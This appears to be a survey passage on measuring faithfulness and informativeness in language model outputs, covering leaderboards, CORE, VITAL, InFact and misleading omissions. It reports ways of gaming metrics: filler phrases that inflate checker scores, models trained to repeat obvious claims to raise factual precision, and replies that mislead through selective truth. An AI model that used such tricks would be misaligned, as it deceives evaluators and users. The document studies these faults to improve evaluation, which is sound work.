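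The last experiment added phrases with no factual content. One was the fragment "the document discusses", which the researchers chose because its word pairs were common in high-scoring summaries. Another asserted that the summary agreed with the document. On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to a summary added 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a factual correction. The gain often exceeded the difference between summaries from small models and those from larger ones such as GPT-4, though GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed.

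Ramprasad and Wallace picked the examples in this table because they were striking. The filler is the fragment for MiniCheck and the assertion for the others.

| Checker | Statement | Original score | With filler added | Filler alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 147 people, 142 of them students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding has benefits for confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
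| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on 29 November 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, adding the filler would change three of the four from fail to pass. Splitting the text into claims would only partly solve this. The PlayStation claim would keep its low score, but the filler could count as a second, supported claim and raise factual precision from 0% to 50%. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to discard claims that give no information about the subject.

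### FACTS Grounding

The benchmark FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) requires a response to be accurate to a supplied document and detailed enough to satisfy the user. It has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each prompt contains a request, a document and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. People wrote the requests, which cover areas such as finance, medicine and law. In one example, a user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for people who do the job now. The designers excluded requests that call for creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

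*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three model judges to grade each response. A response passes only if every claim that needs support from the document has it. The judges come from three different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because models tend to favour their own output. The score is the average of the judges' pass rates.

This rule alone would reward saying almost nothing. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The annual report supports that sentence, but the response gives no reasons. The judges therefore also decide whether each response sufficiently addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. A low score can mean that a model invents things or that it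 evades requests, and the score doesn't show which.

The original judges were also lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each judge on 402 responses that people had labelled. Even with the best prompts, GPT-4o passed 32% of the responses that contained unsupported claims, Claude passed 45% and Gemini 56%. They wrongly failed 17%, 11% and 5% of the sound responses, respectively. Errors of this size make models look more alike than they are. At the three judges' average error rates, and ignoring disqualifications, a model that was faithful in 90% of its responses would score about 84.3% and one that was faithful in 70% would score about 75.5%, so a true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 9.

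Gemini 2.0 Flash led at launch with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Version 2 kept the prompts but used better judges, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) gives results for 15 models, alongside a separate test of short factual questions that the models answer from memory. The table shows six of these models. Most of their scores have a margin of error of about two points, but the margin for Claude Opus 4.5's document score is 3.3.

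| Model | Faithful to the document (version 2) | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Answering more questions correctly from memory did not make a model more faithful to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but 5 points lower with a document. O3 scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash from memory but only about half as high with a document.

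### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has ranked models on summaries since 2023. Each model gets an article and an instruction to summarise it using only what it says, without inferring anything, in at most 20% of the article's length. HHEM, a checker that Vectara trained, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

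By late 2025 the best models had similar hallucination rates, so Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a manual on how a chip's pins determine the way it starts up. Hallucination rates rose, and were higher for complex articles and generally for longer ones. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

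The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate as well, and its list of the top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. A model can still lower its hallucination rate somewhat by declining difficult articles. If a model had a 3% hallucination rate and a 95% answer rate, and would have hallucinated on every article it declined, its rate on the full set would be about 8%.

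The ranking also depends on a single checker, HHEM, with a fixed pass mark. A summary with one wrong word counts the same as one with five invented facts if both score below 0.5, and a vague summary has no penalty comparable to disqualification in FACTS Grounding. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test HHEM, so their results do not show whether filler would inflate its scores.

### LAB-AA and the cost of one hallucination

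A single invented term in a contract summary could mislead a lawyer's client. The legal software company Harvey built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) around the work lawyers do from large collections of documents. In each task, the model receives an instruction and a client's files and must produce a finished piece of work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a fictional $458 million acquisition in which the model must review eight important contracts, find clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memo for the board. To pass, a response must meet all 57 criteria in the rubric, which cover nine legal issues planted in the files.

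This standard is hard to meet even for a model that satisfies nearly every criterion. If a model met each of the 57 criteria 94% of the time, and the criteria were independent, it would meet all of them only about 3% of the time.

Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, runs its own version on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. It reported at launch that Claude Fable 5 led version 1.0, which had no separate check for hallucinations, with 14.2%. Harvey's studies with legal professionals then found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore also checks every deliverable against the source documents. One material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor hallucinations, which are real errors but unlikely to affect the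 legal interpretation, do not affect the score.

Three judges, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, grade each deliverable. If two of them find that it meets every criterion, the task earns two thirds of a point, but it earns nothing if the deliverable contains a material hallucination. The table shows five of the results from early December 2026, all at the models' highest settings.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
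|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met a larger share of criteria than any other model in the top 15 but ranked tenth. It produced material hallucinations at a rate equivalent to about 200 over the 120 tasks, compared with about four for Astra for Law. The averages do not show how many tasks lost their credit, because a memo with several hallucinations loses no more credit than a memo with one. The scores are also based on few successes. Astra for Law earned the equivalent of 25 full passes and GPT-6.2 Astra 18, a gap of seven tasks.

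The scoring rule greatly affects the result. Harvey's earlier *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* defines the hallucination rate as the share of sentences in a response that contain a hallucinated claim. A 200-sentence memo with one invented clause would have a rate of 0.5% by that measure, but would score zero under LAB-AA v1.1 if the error were material.

### When the source is wrong

Suppose a museum leaflet contains a misprint: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." The landing was in 1969. A user asks four models for a summary, and their summaries are identical except for the date. Besides the date, each summary makes three claims that are true and in the leaflet: that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, that Armstrong and Aldrin walked on it, and that Collins stayed in orbit.

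| How the summary gives the date | Claims the leaflet supports | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| "It landed in 1968." | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| "It landed in 1969." | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| "The leaflet gives 1968, but it landed in 1969." | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| "The leaflet dates the landing to 1968." | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The model that corrects the date loses a quarter of its faithfulness score but gets a perfect factuality score, and the model that repeats the misprint gets the reverse. FACTS Grounding would fail both summaries that mention 1969, because Jacovi and colleagues bar outside knowledge even where it conflicts with the document. The summary that only attributes the date to the leaflet scores perfectly on both measures but doesn't warn the reader that the date is wrong. The summary that points out the misprint is probably the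 most useful of the four, but it would fail a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, just as a summary with an invented fact would.

A model judge might still pass the corrected date. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini true claims from Wikipedia, false versions of those claims, and articles altered to support the false versions. With the original articles, the judge scored the false, unsupported claim above the true, supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the altered articles, which contradicted what the judge had learned, it scored the true but unsupported claim above the false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed. An evaluator measuring faithfulness can include some documents with deliberate errors in the test set and check whether the judge follows the document or its own knowledge.

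## Measuring how informative a response is

A model can avoid false claims by writing very little, stating the obvious or repeating itself. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times, which would have perfect factual precision. Scores that count supported claims, such as F1@K, penalize short responses but not repetitive ones. To penalize all three strategies, an evaluator must measure how informative a true response is.

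### Grice's maxims of quantity

Grice's rule about quantity has two maxims, one against saying too little and one against saying too much. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tests small language models with pairs of answers that keep or break each maxim. If someone asks what Thomas ate for supper, "Tomato soup" is enough and "A dish" is too little. If someone asks about a favourite fruit, "Watermelon, which is a fruit" is too much, because the person asking already knows the answer is a fruit.

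Grice had doubts about the limit on extra information, because too much detail might only waste time and the maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But he also saw that extra detail can raise side issues, and that listeners may look for a point in it that the speaker never intended.

Both maxims depend on the purpose of the conversation, and neither comes with a unit of measurement.

### Information as possibilities ruled out

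In the early 1950s the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed a measure that ignores purpose. The less probable a statement is beforehand, the more possibilities it rules out and the more information it carries:

inf(s) = −log p(s)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose a reader knows only that someone was born between 1601 and 2000, and considers each year equally likely. "Born in the twentieth century" leaves 100 of the 400 years, so its probability is 1/4 and it carries 2 bits. "Born in 1952" leaves one year and carries about 8.6 bits. If the reader already knew the century, the vaguer statement would carry 0 bits and the exact year would carry about 6.6.

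The measure does not depend on whether a statement is true. "Born in 1953" also carries 8.6 bits, even if the year is wrong. A contradiction has zero probability and therefore infinite information. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result, remarking that such a sentence is "too informative to be true".

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use a measure that does depend on truth, namely how much a text raises the probability that a listener gives to the actual state of the world. Suppose John has three cats, and a listener thinks that any number from zero to three is equally likely. "John has at least two cats" raises the probability of three from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. Adding "John has at least one cat" gains nothing, because the earlier sentence entails it. If the listener instead believes the false statement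 that John has no cats, the probability of three falls to zero and the information content to minus infinity. Merrill and colleagues model speakers as weighing information against a penalty for things such as length, which gives speakers a reason not to repeat themselves.

A true statement can also be too probable to be worth making. *What's new?* (Rohde, Futrell and Lucas, 2021) compares a room full of people, a room full of zombies and a room full of air. Nobody would bother to report the air, while a report of zombies would be newsworthy but hard to believe. Most earlier research found that people process predictable sentences more easily, but Rohde and colleagues found that in some contexts, such as text messages, sentences about chopping carrots with a shovel were easier to read than sentences about using a knife. Improbable claims are more newsworthy but also more likely to be false,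 so a score that rewarded them without checking their truth would encourage hallucination.

Some evaluations, such as *F-Eval* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), use a language model's probability for a text to measure how much information the text contains. *F-Eval* compares this measure for a prompt and its continuation. But a language model assigns probabilities to wordings, so this method can count a spelling mistake as information.

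### Settling a question or a decision

Counting bits ignores what the information is about. A person's shoe size may carry as many bits as her birth year, but it doesn't answer "When was she born?" Linguists such as Craige Roberts therefore judge a statement by whether it helps answer the question under discussion. The question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each possible answer, and a complete answer rules out all but one group.

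In 2003 the philosopher Robert van Rooij proposed measuring the value of an answer by how much it improves the decision the asker is trying to make. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who asks "Do you have iced tea?" at a café that has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay.

Suppose the customer values iced coffee at 8, going to another café at 5, soda at 4 and wine at 0. The customer considers only the drinks that the reply mentions, and each drink was equally likely to be in stock.

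| Reply | Settles the question asked | Semantic information | Value of the customer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | Yes | Lowest | 5 |
| "No, but we have soda." | Yes | Middle | 5 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee." | Yes | Middle | 8 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay." | Yes | Highest | 8 |

All four replies fully answer the literal question. Semantic information is highest for the full list but does not distinguish soda from iced coffee. The decision-based account does distinguish them, but it ranks the full list equal to iced coffee alone unless the evaluator penalizes length.

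The accounts also give different results for the birth year. A librarian who shelves biographies by century needs only "born in the twentieth century", so the extra 6.6 bits in "born in 1952" are no use to her. A test that always prefers the more specific answer therefore uses semantic information as its standard, even if its designers don't say so.

### Over-informative answers

Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues asked participants to read short scenes like the one in the café and type their own replies. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) reports that 52% of the replies offered only the closest substitute, such as the iced coffee, 20% offered nothing, 18% mentioned a similar but less suitable option, and 10% listed everything.

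These results could mean that people name whatever most resembles the requested item. A further experiment therefore kept the options the same and changed the asker's purpose, and people changed their suggestions to suit it. In an invented example, a neighbour asks for a candle. A torch would be the best substitute during a power cut, but a sparkler would be better for a birthday cake.

The models of the time mostly did not. The table compares people with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, in the experiment that varied the purpose.

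| What the reply offers | People | GPT-3, no example | GPT-3, one example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best option for the purpose | 33% | 6% | 54% |
| The option most like the requested item | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| Another similar option, or a mixture | 33% | 31% | 15% |
| An unrelated option | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Every option | 3% | 42% | 0% |
| No option | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Something else | 13% | 12% | 5% |

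One example of a good answer was enough to stop GPT-3 from listing every option. When given an explanation of the reasoning but no example answer, it still listed every option 39% of the time. Effort may explain part of the difference between people and models, because participants had to type each option and could not paste.

The 2025 paper adds evidence that people think about the asker's goals. When 50 participants explained why a reply was reasonable, 43% of their explanations mentioned the asker's goals or preferences, and another 20% mentioned features that served those goals. Only 21% appealed to general similarity. A program that used GPT-4o-mini to estimate the asker's possible goals in a separate step produced answers closer to the human pattern than GPT-4o-mini did with a single prompt that included a worked example.

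Newer chatbots still add a lot of unnecessary text. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that need only a short reply: 60 unclear or empty messages such as "help", 126 factual questions and 118 requests for one line of code. Each prompt comes with the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient, such as "Jupiter" for the largest planet. YapBench counts the characters in a chatbot's reply beyond that length, takes the median for each kind of prompt and averages the three medians.

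Of 76 models on YapBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest average, at 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 averaged 87, with medians of 190 on unclear messages, about 50 on factual questions and 21 on code. YapBench does not check correctness, so a wrong one-word answer or an empty response can get a perfect score. It also counts a true and interesting fact about Jupiter as excess.

Length is a poor guide to informativeness. In a cooperative building task in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), message length correlated only weakly with whether the receiving model acted correctly, and the shortest messages were not reliably worse than longer ones. The content of the message mattered more, especially for the stronger of the two receiving models.

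### TruthfulQA: a separate score

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, was an early benchmark that scored truth and informativeness separately. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds, invite answers based on common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. An answer counts as informative if it gives relevant information that reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

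Scoring informativeness separately made a large difference. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged caution, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same measures. On truthfulness alone, a model that always replied "I have no comment" would have scored higher than both GPT-3 and the human.

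A yes-or-no judgement of informativeness works for short answers, but it gives little information about a long biography in which most claims are obvious and a few are useful.

### CORE: ignoring obvious and repeated claims

CORE, the filter that Jiang and colleagues designed, applies semantic information to individual claims. It works between the step that splits a text into claims and the step that checks them:

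1. The evaluator, or a language model, lists claims that are almost certain to be true of any subject of that kind. For biographies these include "the subject is a person" and "the subject exists".
2. Each claim c from the response gets the weight −log P(c | H), where H is the list of obvious claims. A trained model estimates the probability. The filter drops claims that follow from the list.
3. The filter selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight. No claim in the set may entail another, and a minimum share of them must follow from the original text.

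The usual checker then calculates factual precision from the selected claims alone. Suppose a splitter extracts four claims about the invented botanist Ada Brenner: she was a person, she was a botanist, she was a Swiss botanist, and she was born in Basel. Only the birthplace is wrong, so ordinary precision is 75%. CORE drops "a person" because it is obvious and "a botanist" because "a Swiss botanist" entails it. One of the two remaining claims is true, so precision falls to 50%.

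The weighting can also lower the score of a model that asserts every possible answer. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting it into "heads" and "tails" gives a precision of 50%. The combined claim is impossible, so it weighs more than the two parts together. If the splitter includes the combined claim, CORE selects it instead of the parts, and the score is zero.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the much older and smaller GPT-2 to exploit factual precision. Some versions learned to state the obvious and others to repeat easy facts. The table shows their factual precision on biographies, measured with FActScore.

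| Model | Without CORE | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the CORE filter, GPT-2's text scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies despite containing almost no information. With the filter, the ordinary biographies ranked first. The same held in tests on culture, geography and medicine. In medicine, however, CORE also lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues judged the filter by its effect on these artificial texts and did not compare its scores with human judgments, so it is unclear which medical score is more accurate.

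CORE does not require a response to contain anything in particular, so a single true and unobvious claim scores 100%. *FrankenReport* (2026) uses the weight itself as a score, averaging it over the claims in each section of a long report. Here, the obvious claims are those already in the section's outline. This average has a similar weakness, because deleting everything except the most surprising claim would raise it.

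### VITAL: weighting claims by importance

A claim that isn't obvious may still be irrelevant to the user's question. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, give the example of a user who asks how many planets the solar system has. One long response correctly gives the number as eight, another lists the planets without giving the number, and a third gives it as nine. All three get similarly high precision and recall, because the number is only one claim among many.

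For the VITAL scores, GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. Precision then covers only the vital claims, and recall covers only the vital facts in a list that GPT-4o draws up from source documents. Two stricter checks flag whole responses, one for any unsupported vital claim and the other for any missing vital fact.

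Suppose the response that says "nine" also correctly names the eight planets, and only the number is vital. Its ordinary precision is eight of nine, or 89%, and its vital precision is zero. The response without a number has an ordinary precision of 100% and no vital claims, so only recall can detect the omission. Measured by semantic information, however, a complete list of the planets is more informative than the number alone, because it entails that there are eight, even though the reader has to count.

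To test the scores, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then alter each answer by removing or falsifying the most important information. These are the results for questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
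| Recall, all listed facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Responses with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Responses missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Falsifying the key information lowered ordinary precision by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Omissions were harder to detect. The check for missing facts flagged 68.1% of the responses with key information removed, but it also flagged 54.3% of the originals. Some of those originals may have had gaps or errors, and others may have been flagged because of mistakes in the labels or the checking.

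The labels are the weak point. Even for questions with one correct answer, GPT-4o labelled an average of 4.3 claims per original response as vital. For open-ended questions it labelled 11.3, and the scores separated good responses from altered ones less well. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace in a biography. They also leave open where numerical weights should come from, but suggest that the answer may depend on users' preferences and the type of question.

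### GRANOLA QA and InFact: rewarding specific answers

An evaluator can grade how specific each short answer is. GRANOLA QA, which Gal Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024, lists correct answers at several levels of detail, such as a full date of birth and the year alone. An answer that matches any level counts as accurate, and one that matches a more specific level gets a higher informativeness score. Yona and colleagues found that models tended to give specific answers that were often wrong. A method that sampled several answers and gave the most specific answer consistent with them raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average. If the sampled answers were 1951, 1952 and 1958, the model could answer "in the 1950s".

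Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, used such levels to train models. Level 1 is the most specific, and an answer at level j earns a reward of 1/√j. An abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer −1. In their example, the question is where Barack Obama was born:

| Answer | Level | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kapiolani Medical Center, Honolulu, Hawaii, United States | 1 | 1 |
| Honolulu, Hawaii, United States | 2 | 0.71 |
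| United States | 3 | 0.58 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 |
| A wrong place | – | −1 |

Naming a hospital with confidence q has an expected reward of 2q − 1, so a model that is certain of the country gains by naming a hospital instead only if q is at least 79%. The reward depends on an answer's position in the list, not on how many possibilities it rules out. Adding a level between city and country would lower the reward for "United States" without making that answer less informative.

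Training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GRANOLA QA from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. Without this training, a prompt asking the model for the most informative answer, or no answer if it didn't know, raised accuracy to 71.2% but informativeness only to 56.8.

On TriviaQA, the trained model answered 70.1% of its attempted questions correctly, up from 53.5%. But it abstained on about a third of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%, while the share it answered incorrectly fell from 46.5% to about 20%. On this test, the model made fewer errors partly by answering fewer questions, although Cohen and colleagues say that accuracy and informativeness improved without a tradeoff.

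They also examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes. In 13% of them, the answer was much longer than the original model's. The researchers suspect that training taught the models to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

### Whether to put informativeness into the score

A score that leaves out informativeness rewards evasion. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) states a useful minimum requirement that a score should not rise, on average, when a change to the response adds no task-relevant information. Factual precision fails this requirement whenever a model can improve its score by repeating a true claim. Saying too little can also mislead. In an item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), someone asks how Alex's performance was, and the reply "Alex sang a song"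 suggests that it was dull.

Informativeness is much harder to grade consistently than whether a date is correct, partly because evaluators define it differently. The guidelines in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combine completeness, correctness and helpfulness in one rating, so a false detail lowers a summary's score for informativeness. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) bases its rating only on whether an answer provides everything the question asked for. It rates conciseness separately and warns that conciseness may conflict with completeness. *CIG* (2026), a study of public deliberation, rates each claim partly by whether it adds something new to the discussion. Repeating an essential fact could therefore score well under *OpeNLGauge* and badly under *CIG*.

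Even with one definition, people disagree about how much information is enough. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether responses to Reddit posts gave adequate information without unnecessary detail or omissions. Two people reviewed 150 of its judgments. One agreed with 71% of them and the other with 82%, and the published agreement figures imply that the two reviewers disagreed with each other on about 15%. Borisov and colleagues used much simpler prompts but still had to rewrite or remove those on which reviewers repeatedly disagreed about the shortest sufficient answer. They acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

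Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers. Borisov and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers to simple problems, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right. They also cite evidence that wordy answers are often less accurate and that models write more when they are uncertain. Training a model on such a judge's informativeness ratings could therefore lead to longer answers and more errors.

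A reward for detail also encourages guessing unless wrong answers cost enough to offset it, as in the InFact reward.

Evaluators can report truth and informativeness separately, as TruthfulQA did. This avoids having to decide how much weight to give each, and it shows whether a low-scoring model is wrong or evasive. Evaluators can also state the asker's purpose in each prompt, as Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues did when they varied the scenes. Graders can then judge more easily whether an answer gives enough information for that purpose, but the test no longer measures how well a model infers an unstated purpose.

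## Content that a response implies or presupposes

Readers infer more from a text than it states. A guest who reads "Some of our rooms have heating" on a hotel's website will conclude that the others don't. An evaluator who checks only stated content may therefore pass a response that misleads readers. The evaluator may also reject a harmless response by reading it too literally. In an example from van Deemter, a forecast for a sunny day includes the phrase "wall-to-wall sunshine", which an evaluator might mark as a hallucination because the weather data contain nothing about walls.

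### Presupposition, implicature and background

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. For example, "The factory stopped dumping waste in 2020" presupposes that the factory used to dump waste. Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether the presupposition remains. "The factory did not stop dumping waste in 2020" still takes the earlier dumping for granted. Verbs such as "stop" and "regret" carry presuppositions, and so do many phrases with "the". For example, "The King of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king.

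Suppose a response contains the sentence about the factory, but the factory never dumped any waste. A splitter might extract two claims, that the factory used to dump waste and that it did not do so after 2020. Only the second is true, so factual precision is 50%, even though the sentence makes a false accusation. A negated sentence such as "The factory has not stopped dumping waste" is even riskier, because a checker may find no record of the factory stopping and mark the sentence as true.

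A scalar implicature arises when a speaker uses a weak word although a stronger one was available. "Some of the samples passed" suggests that not all of them did, because a speaker who knew that all had passed would normally say so. Like other implicatures, it passes the cancellation test, because the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction. Suppose a document reports that all 12 samples passed, and a summary says that some did. An entailment checker gives the summary full marks because the document entails it. An evaluator who also counts the implied claim, "not all of them passed", would give the summary one out of two because the document contradicts that claim.

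A sentence can also make one claim as its main point and mention another in the background. In "The clinic, which opened in 2017, has halved its waiting times", the main point is the waiting times. Someone who replies "That's not true" is most naturally disputing the waiting times, and would have to mention the year to dispute it. Negating the sentence leaves the claim about the year in place, but unlike a typical presupposition, that claim can be new to the reader. Ordinary factual precision counts the two claims equally, but a wrong year might not affect a score that weights claims by importance, as VITAL does.

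### A misleading reply with no false sentence

Suppose a user pastes in this notice in late September and asks, "Can my children swim at Marl Bay this weekend?"

"The sea at Marl Bay passed all four water tests in June and failed all four in August. The council closed the beach to swimmers on 1 September because of sewage, and it remains closed. Lifeguards patrolled daily all summer."

The model replies, "The sea at Marl Bay passed all four water tests in June. Lifeguards patrolled daily all summer."

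| What the user comes to believe | Source of the belief | Does the notice support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sea passed all four tests in June | Stated | Yes |
| Lifeguards patrolled daily all summer | Stated | Yes |
| The water is clean enough for swimming | Implied by the test results | No |
| The beach is open | Implied by the silence about a closure | No |

A claim-by-claim check covers only the two stated claims, so the reply gets a factual precision of 100%. Including the implied claims would lower precision to 50%. Factual recall would fall if the closure were on the list of required facts, but the omission would count as a missing fact, not a false claim. The answer "I don't know" would have even lower recall, although it would not mislead a family into visiting a polluted beach.

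The logicians Chiaki Sakama, Martin Caminada and Andreas Herzig formally defined this kind of misleading in 2010, and van Deemter adapts two of their definitions to generated text. C(p) means that the text communicates p, and B(p) means that the reader believes p.

- Half-truth: C(p), not C(r), and B(p → r), where p is true and r is false.
- Withheld information: not C(q), and B(q → C(q)), where q is true.

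The June results are a half-truth because they are true (p), but the reader takes them to mean that the water is clean now (r), which is false. The closure (q) is withheld information. The reader assumes that the reply would have mentioned a closure, and so concludes that the beach is open. Van Deemter's own example of withheld information is a weather forecast that does not mention an approaching hurricane. For half-truths, he repeats an example from Sakama and colleagues, in which a man boasts of his permanent job without saying that his employer is almost bankrupt.

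Neither formula refers to the writer's intentions, so an evaluator can apply both to a language model without deciding whether it has intentions. Because both formulas refer to the reader's beliefs, the evaluator has to specify a reader as well as a reference. For example, a lifeguard who already knew about the closure would not be misled.

Detecting such cases automatically is difficult. Van Deemter wrote in 2024 that no existing entailment system could do it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested vision-language models on news previews, some of which misled readers by omission. Even the more accurate models tended to label previews "not misleading" and often missed subtle omissions. Models with reasoning caught more of the misleading previews but also raised more false alarms.

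### Questions that presuppose something false

A model can also adopt a false presupposition from the user. The question "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" presupposes that power plants store current, which they don't. If a model answers by describing a storage method, it confirms the mistake. When a listener accepts a presupposition without comment, linguists call it accommodation. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use this idea in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

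The question about power plants comes from *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of about 8,400 questions posted on a Reddit forum. Annotators found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions, relying on the most upvoted comment on each one. A correct reply to such a question identifies and corrects the false presupposition. The best system that had to find its own evidence detected false presuppositions with an F1 score of 67.1 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect). People who searched the web scored 70.9, and people who could read the top comment scored 85.1.

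The best-known question of this type is how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) counts "It was Noah, not Moses" as correct and "Two of each kind" as the intuitive error. It also used new variants, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, because models trained on the original question could pass by remembering the trick. Such errors appeared as language models developed and then disappeared in GPT-4. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likewise attributes the answer "Two" to early or smaller models, so the original question is of little use for testing current ones.

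People notice a false word in a question more easily when it is less similar to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used this finding to design questions with strong and weak impostors, which are false words more or less similar to the right one. One question asks in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat, and an easier version calls him a mouse. The instructions gave an example and told the models to say "wrong" if they detected an error. This tests whether a model can find an error when warned, which is easier than volunteering a correction.

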